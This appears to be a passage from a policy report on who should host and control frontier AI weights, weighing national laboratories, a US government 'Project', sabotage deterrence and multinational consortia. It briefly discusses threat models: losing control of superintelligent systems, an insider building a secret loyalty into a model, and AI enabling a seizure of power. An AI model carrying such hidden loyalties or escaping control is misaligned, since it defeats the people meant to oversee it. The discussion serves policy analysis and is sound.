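The national laboratories can offer guarded machines and cleared staff as well as land. Their plans for AI are mostly about science and national security research. In 2024 DOE proposed the Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) initiative, under which the laboratories would build AI systems using their own data and supercomputers. President Trump's Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025, similarly directs DOE to connect the laboratories' computers, data and models in a single research platform. Neither programme was primarily a plan to protect a company's model weights.

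The three weapons laboratories have also worked on federated training, which lets them train a shared model without pooling their data. Each laboratory trains the model on data that stays on its own machines and passes on only the resulting changes to the weights. This protects the data but does much less to protect the model, because every participating site normally holds a copy of it, so a developer worried about theft would have to guard three sites instead of one.

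The laboratories' clearest success with a frontier company is running a copy of OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers use the model for work such as studying how plutonium ages. Running a finished model like this takes far less computing power than training a new one.

Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, according to NNSA (2025). OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Venado's chips are newer and faster, so the gap in computing power is smaller than the gap in chip counts, but frontier training has grown much larger since GPT-4. IFP estimated that the GPT-4 cluster drew around 30 megawatts. The first phase at Portsmouth would have about 27 times as much power, and the full 8 gigawatts would be more than 260 times as much.

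DOE is planning larger laboratory machines. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which would narrow the gap considerably. But a laboratory would need gigawatts of new power to match Portsmouth. It would face the same shortages of gas turbines and transmission lines as the companies, and its guards and cleared staff would not shorten the wait.

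## Who should run the site: companies, the US government or several governments

The government owns part of the land at Portsmouth, but OpenAI will decide what to train there. The main argument for having the state direct the most advanced AI work itself is that whoever has the best systems could win wars.

### The argument for "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Fortune (2025) compared his aim with that of George Kennan's "Long Telegram", which tried to alert American officials to the Soviet threat in 1946. The argument runs roughly as follows:

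1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will decide military power. A lead of a few months could be decisive in a war.
2. Start-ups cannot keep it from China once Chinese intelligence makes stealing it a top priority.
3. No chief executive or company board should command such a weapon. Only the government has a chain of command that has proved itself with nuclear arms.
4. Companies that compete with each other will neglect safety, and regulation will be too slow once the situation changes every week.
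5. The US government must therefore take charge, in what Aschenbrenner calls "The Project".

He expected it to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The AI companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Their researchers would not have to become military employees, but a few hundred of them would move to a secure location, and the state would guard the data centres. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could return to civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology to build the 707 airliner.

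Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also calls it the only sane option. A forecast that the state will step in doesn't show that it should. So far the government has become more involved without taking over. Under a White House order of June 2026, companies can voluntarily let the government preview their most advanced models before anyone else outside the company gets them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

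### How well the premises hold up

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *The Leopold Model* that nearly all of the argument depends on AI progress accelerating until machines far surpass people. Without that acceleration, a government would have no reason to start The Project, though AI companies would still need much better security. Fast progress since 2024 has weakened this objection.

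Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, points out in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) that to go further and dominate its rivals militarily, a state would probably have to overcome their nuclear deterrent. He says this would be hard, but thinks new weapons designed with AI might make it possible.

Mowshowitz agrees with Aschenbrenner that the companies' defences against theft are inadequate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, asserting that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. Even so, the government could provide most of its security help at privately owned sites. Merging the companies' projects might not make the weights safer either, according to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means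 a system at least as capable as people across all mental tasks.) Forethought reasons that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government security, but China would attack it harder and perhaps sooner. And if spies already work at several companies, a merger would bring them into one organisation unless vetting caught them.

The most serious objection is to the third premise, about who should be in command. Forethought tentatively argues that centralising development in a single project would do more harm than good, chiefly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. Someone inside it could more easily build a secret loyalty into a model. The project would also have little commercial pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind.

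Aschenbrenner replies that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to. He argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long prevented this, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. But he also notes in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. This weakens his reply, because a president with the same systems might not need the generals' cooperation either.

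As a safeguard, Aschenbrenner suggests having the Senate confirm the project's leaders, since Congress as a whole did not know about the Manhattan Project. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access, and barring the project from political lobbying. But it doubts that such rules would last, because the government could repeal them, whereas competing companies check each other to survive.

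The remaining question is whether a single project would be safer. It would end the race between American companies, and pooling their computing power might lengthen the lead over China. Aschenbrenner wants to use some of that lead to make the systems safe. Forethought doubts the lead would grow much. Bureaucracy could slow the project, and China might centralise its own efforts or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would also find it hard to pause.

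Mowshowitz thinks that pushing faster towards superintelligence is a mistake. He and Aschenbrenner agree that building it will end in disaster unless someone learns to control such systems, but they disagree about how hard control is and whether the alternatives to a race are hopeless. Mowshowitz allows that having fewer projects could make an international agreement easier to reach. In *Winning Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the winner would do next. America's atomic bomb immediately made other countries want one, and Gwern doesn't consider asking the AI for a way out a serious plan.

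### The Commission's call for a Manhattan Project

The idea gained official backing in November 2024. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The executive branch would get broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Pentagon would give their supplies a "DX" rating, its highest priority, so manufacturers would have to fill those orders first.

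The chapter's evidence fits this recommendation poorly. The Commission found that the United States led in most of the building blocks of AI. It cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, even though China had invested more than $150 billion in its chip industry since 2014. It also cited research showing that most of China's state investment funds fell short of their goals because of bureaucracy, poor management and aversion to risk. China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030, but the chapter does not identify a Chinese crash programme to build AGI.

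Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, defended it in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He argued that the United States should expect China's progress to surprise it and not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. When Axios asked about humans losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. That is a reason to prefer US control to Chinese control, but it doesn't apply if nobody can control the system.

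A public American project could also prompt China to start the rival project it is meant to beat. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* reports the physicist Stephen Hsu's view that China had no such project in 2024 and was content to catch up later. Hsu thinks Chinese science avoids daring leaps but follows very well once the government sets a clear target, which a US crash programme would provide. This is one observer's impression, and China's plans may have changed since.

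### A target for sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, set out a different objection. A state close to superintelligence would endanger every other country if it lost control of the system, and could dominate its rivals if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before either happens, by corrupting its training runs or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could deter any state from making an outright bid for dominance.

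A US Manhattan Project would be such a bid. Hendrycks expects rivals to find its data centres easily and attack them. He adds that many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries or could not get a security clearance. He also argues that defending everything against a superpower would make the United States much less competitive.

He still wants strong security, but mainly against terrorists and insiders. In RAND's terms, that means reaching SL3 or SL4 before attempting SL5. He also wants governments to track advanced chips, place data centres far from cities, inspect them and monitor them with tamper-evident cameras. This is a problem for anyone who wants an SL5 site, because if peace depends on each side being able to disrupt the other's work, a site that nobody can inspect or reach could make a rival more nervous.

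Readers of Hendrycks's post doubted that the threat would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Cyberattacks seldom disable anything for more than a few weeks, and the companies have dozens of large campuses. A rival also might not be able to tell from outside when a project was close to success. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to later critics that capable states would act if a rival were pulling decisively ahead.

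If they are right, private ownership offers limited protection. An 8-gigawatt campus is easy to find whoever runs it, and a rival that feared superintelligence would care more about the machines than about who owns them. Declaring a government project would mostly give that rival proof of the government's intent.

### Opponents of state control

Libertarians would object to state control even if no foreign power were watching. The fullest statement of their objection is Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute. Thierer was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that Trump officials had discussed taking stakes in them.

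Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and officials choosing which companies to support would probably have missed them. Companies would also put more effort into pleasing those officials. Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the agency that set US airline fares and routes in the 1970s, found it so captured by the airlines that he helped abolish it.

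Thierer's most specific worry is that a government stake in an AI company would let officials influence speech through the answers its models give. The Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. That case shows that a government can interfere without owning a company outright, but it is much weaker evidence about a government that only guards a building or checks its locks. Thierer prefers generally applicable regulations to public ownership, so he might accept a security standard for every developer, though he also dislikes licensing and compliance mandates. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise favour light regulation.

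Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, object on more practical grounds. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that the private sector built the strongest models, even in China, where the state is far more powerful. TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises his conclusion that nationalisation would cost America its lead. Kuiken would answer that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also worked through contracts with industry. But contractors build what the government orders, so Cowen's argument is strongest if officials order the wrong thing.

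Supporters of open models want developers to publish their weights so that anyone can inspect, run and modify them. They expect a secret site to become a monopoly, whether a company or a state runs it. One reader of Hendrycks's post similarly wanted safety research done in public so that every laboratory could use it. Aschenbrenner objects that publication would hand superintelligence to China and to terrorists. He expected open models to trail the best ones by a couple of years, but RUSI reports that the gap has narrowed sharply. If the gap is now months, even a perfectly secure site could protect a lead of only roughly that length. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's first premise would still value that lead highly.

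### Nationalisation from the left

The journalist Spencer Ackerman agrees with Aschenbrenner that private executives should not control a weapon of mass destruction. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he cites a draft federal bill from Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is a harsh reading of a threshold for government intervention.

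In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman argues that the owners should get nothing. The government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. The plan faces serious legal obstacles. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

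Ackerman objects to the AI industry embedding itself in the security state, but nationalisation would hand the models to that state. His plan would therefore work only if voters changed the government first, or at least soon afterwards.

### What the Pentagon could do without a site

Opponents of government sites often fear that the military would use the models in ways their developers reject. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure the military can put even on a company that keeps its own weights.

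Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

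The government can also use export controls to put pressure on developers. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary used them to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid compliance problems. It warns that a company in this position has little leverage to refuse the next "voluntary" request, and recommends shared industry standards so that the government cannot press developers one at a time.

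Private custody still helped Anthropic, which could refuse the Pentagon's terms and argue its case in court, though doing so hurt the company. A government project might not include a separate company that could refuse.

The appeals ruling could also make officials more eager to host models themselves. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. One way to reduce that risk is to run a fixed copy on a government machine, as Los Alamos does with o3, and let the developer change it only with permission. That would make it harder for the developer to enforce limits on use.

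### Sharing control among several governments

RUSI observes that the June order also showed America's allies that Washington could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight. A multinational facility would give them a share of control, and it could follow at least three models.

Aschenbrenner proposes an American-led coalition that would include Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against other countries without each other's consent. Countries outside the coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects to build it.

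That precedent is discouraging. Most of the work and the factories were in the United States. In 1946 Congress passed a law that largely cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and Britain went on to build its own bomb.

A "CERN for AI" would be modeled on the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and most decisions need only a simple majority, so no single member has a general veto. But CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. Those rules suit particle physics, but a site built to keep model weights secret would have to drop the openness requirement and probably could not avoid military interest.

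Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a stricter arrangement in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). A single, highly secure consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. The consortium would presumably hold the only frontier weights, which would leave fewer places to guard. The paper sets aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

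None of these arrangements fully settles who holds the weights. The machines must be located in some country, and its government could seize them even if the treaty forbids it. Giving every member a copy of the weights would remove the host's advantage, but it would also increase the number of places they could be stolen from. Members could instead encrypt the stored weights and divide the key so that nobody could load the model alone. Everyone with an essential part of the key could then veto loading the model. The host might still try to extract the weights while the model was running.

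*AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that how to design the institution in charge of a dominant AI project could be the highest-stakes constitutional question in history. If several governments run the project and each has a veto, any one of them can block an urgent response to an attack. Under majority voting, the United States could lose a vote on how to use systems that American companies built.

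This helps to explain why no state has built such a facility. America has the leading companies and would give up the most. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, if progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI could choose whether to share its power, and a country that expects to be first has little reason to give up that choice early. Meanwhile, other governments are investing in their own systems. RUSI notes that British companies including BAE Systems have announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that the European Commission has proposed measures to build up European technology. Countries that supply the chip industry, such as Japan and South Korea, may have the most bargaining power, because an American project would need their cooperation anyway.
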